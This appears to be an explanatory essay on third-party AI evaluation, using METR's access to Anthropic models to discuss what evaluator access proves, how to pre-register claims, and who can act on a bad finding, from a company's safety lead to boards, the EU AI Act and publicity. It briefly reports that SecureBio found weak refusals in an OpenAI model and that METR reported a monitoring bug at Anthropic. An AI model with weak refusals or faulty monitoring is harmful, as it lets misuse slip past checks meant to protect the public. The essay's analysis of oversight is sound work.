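After several companies promised evaluators access, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (September 2026) raised the question of how to make the results useful. METR's work at Anthropic is a good test of the title's claim. METR described its access as unprecedented, but a sceptic of rapid AI self-improvement complained that the published report "is missing too much". According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate most needed more and better concrete evidence.

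Besides redaction, another reason is that access produces material that looks impressive but proves little. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because staff had given them little thought and because a faster employee does not make the whole company proportionally faster. A less careful evaluator could have reported the figure as a main finding. METR and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of the stronger material.

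The access did matter, though, because METR could not have calculated its figure of 1.9 without data on unreleased models. The speed-up was much easier to doubt on public models alone. The access also led METR to a conclusion that was awkward for its host.

An evaluator can make better use of its access by writing down, before it starts, the claim it is testing and the results that would refute it. It can then list what it asked for and did not get. METR had few such gaps. Anthropic withheld a small number of items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

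### Who acts on a bad result

A bad result may reach the company's safety lead, its board, a government or the public. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the company make a senior safety employee formally accountable for answering each finding. They say serious or unresolved concerns should go to an oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company should then publish which recommendations it will adopt and how, and report its progress. They want the worst unresolved cases to go to a government body as these arrangements mature.

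The safety lead is the quickest to act but the least independent, because they usually report to the chief executive who wants to launch the model. The contract should therefore set a deadline after which the evaluator may go directly to the board. Otherwise a concern can stay with the safety lead until launch day.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, about the version released in early 2026, thezvi lists Anthropic's chief science officer, chief executive, board and Trust as able to veto a major advance in capability. He adds that the company can change the policy at any time, and he sees little in it likely to bind Anthropic in any important way. An outside evaluator has no veto and can only give the people who do have one a reason to use it.

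Developers do fix faults that outside auditors find. OpenAI changed GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio found weak refusals, and Anthropic fixed a monitoring bug within a day of METR reporting it. Both fixes were easy, whereas stopping a launch is a much bigger sacrifice. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it did so after its own internal tests.

Governments have more power than evaluators to limit access to a model. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the US government restricted or delayed access to leading models twice in the summer of 2026. But neither the Commission nor the US government has to act when an evaluator finds a problem. Illinois's audits, compulsory from 2028, could lead to a fine but could not directly halt a model.

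The remaining way to influence a company is publicity, which can bring pressure from customers, investors and legislators. Anthropic, which was about to sell shares, answered METR's report on the day it came out. But publicity works only if the evaluator can publish, and Mother Jones points out that companies still decide whether groups like METR get access, so these groups are far less independent than bank examiners. An evaluator that expects to be ignored inside the company should settle its right to publish before it agrees to start.
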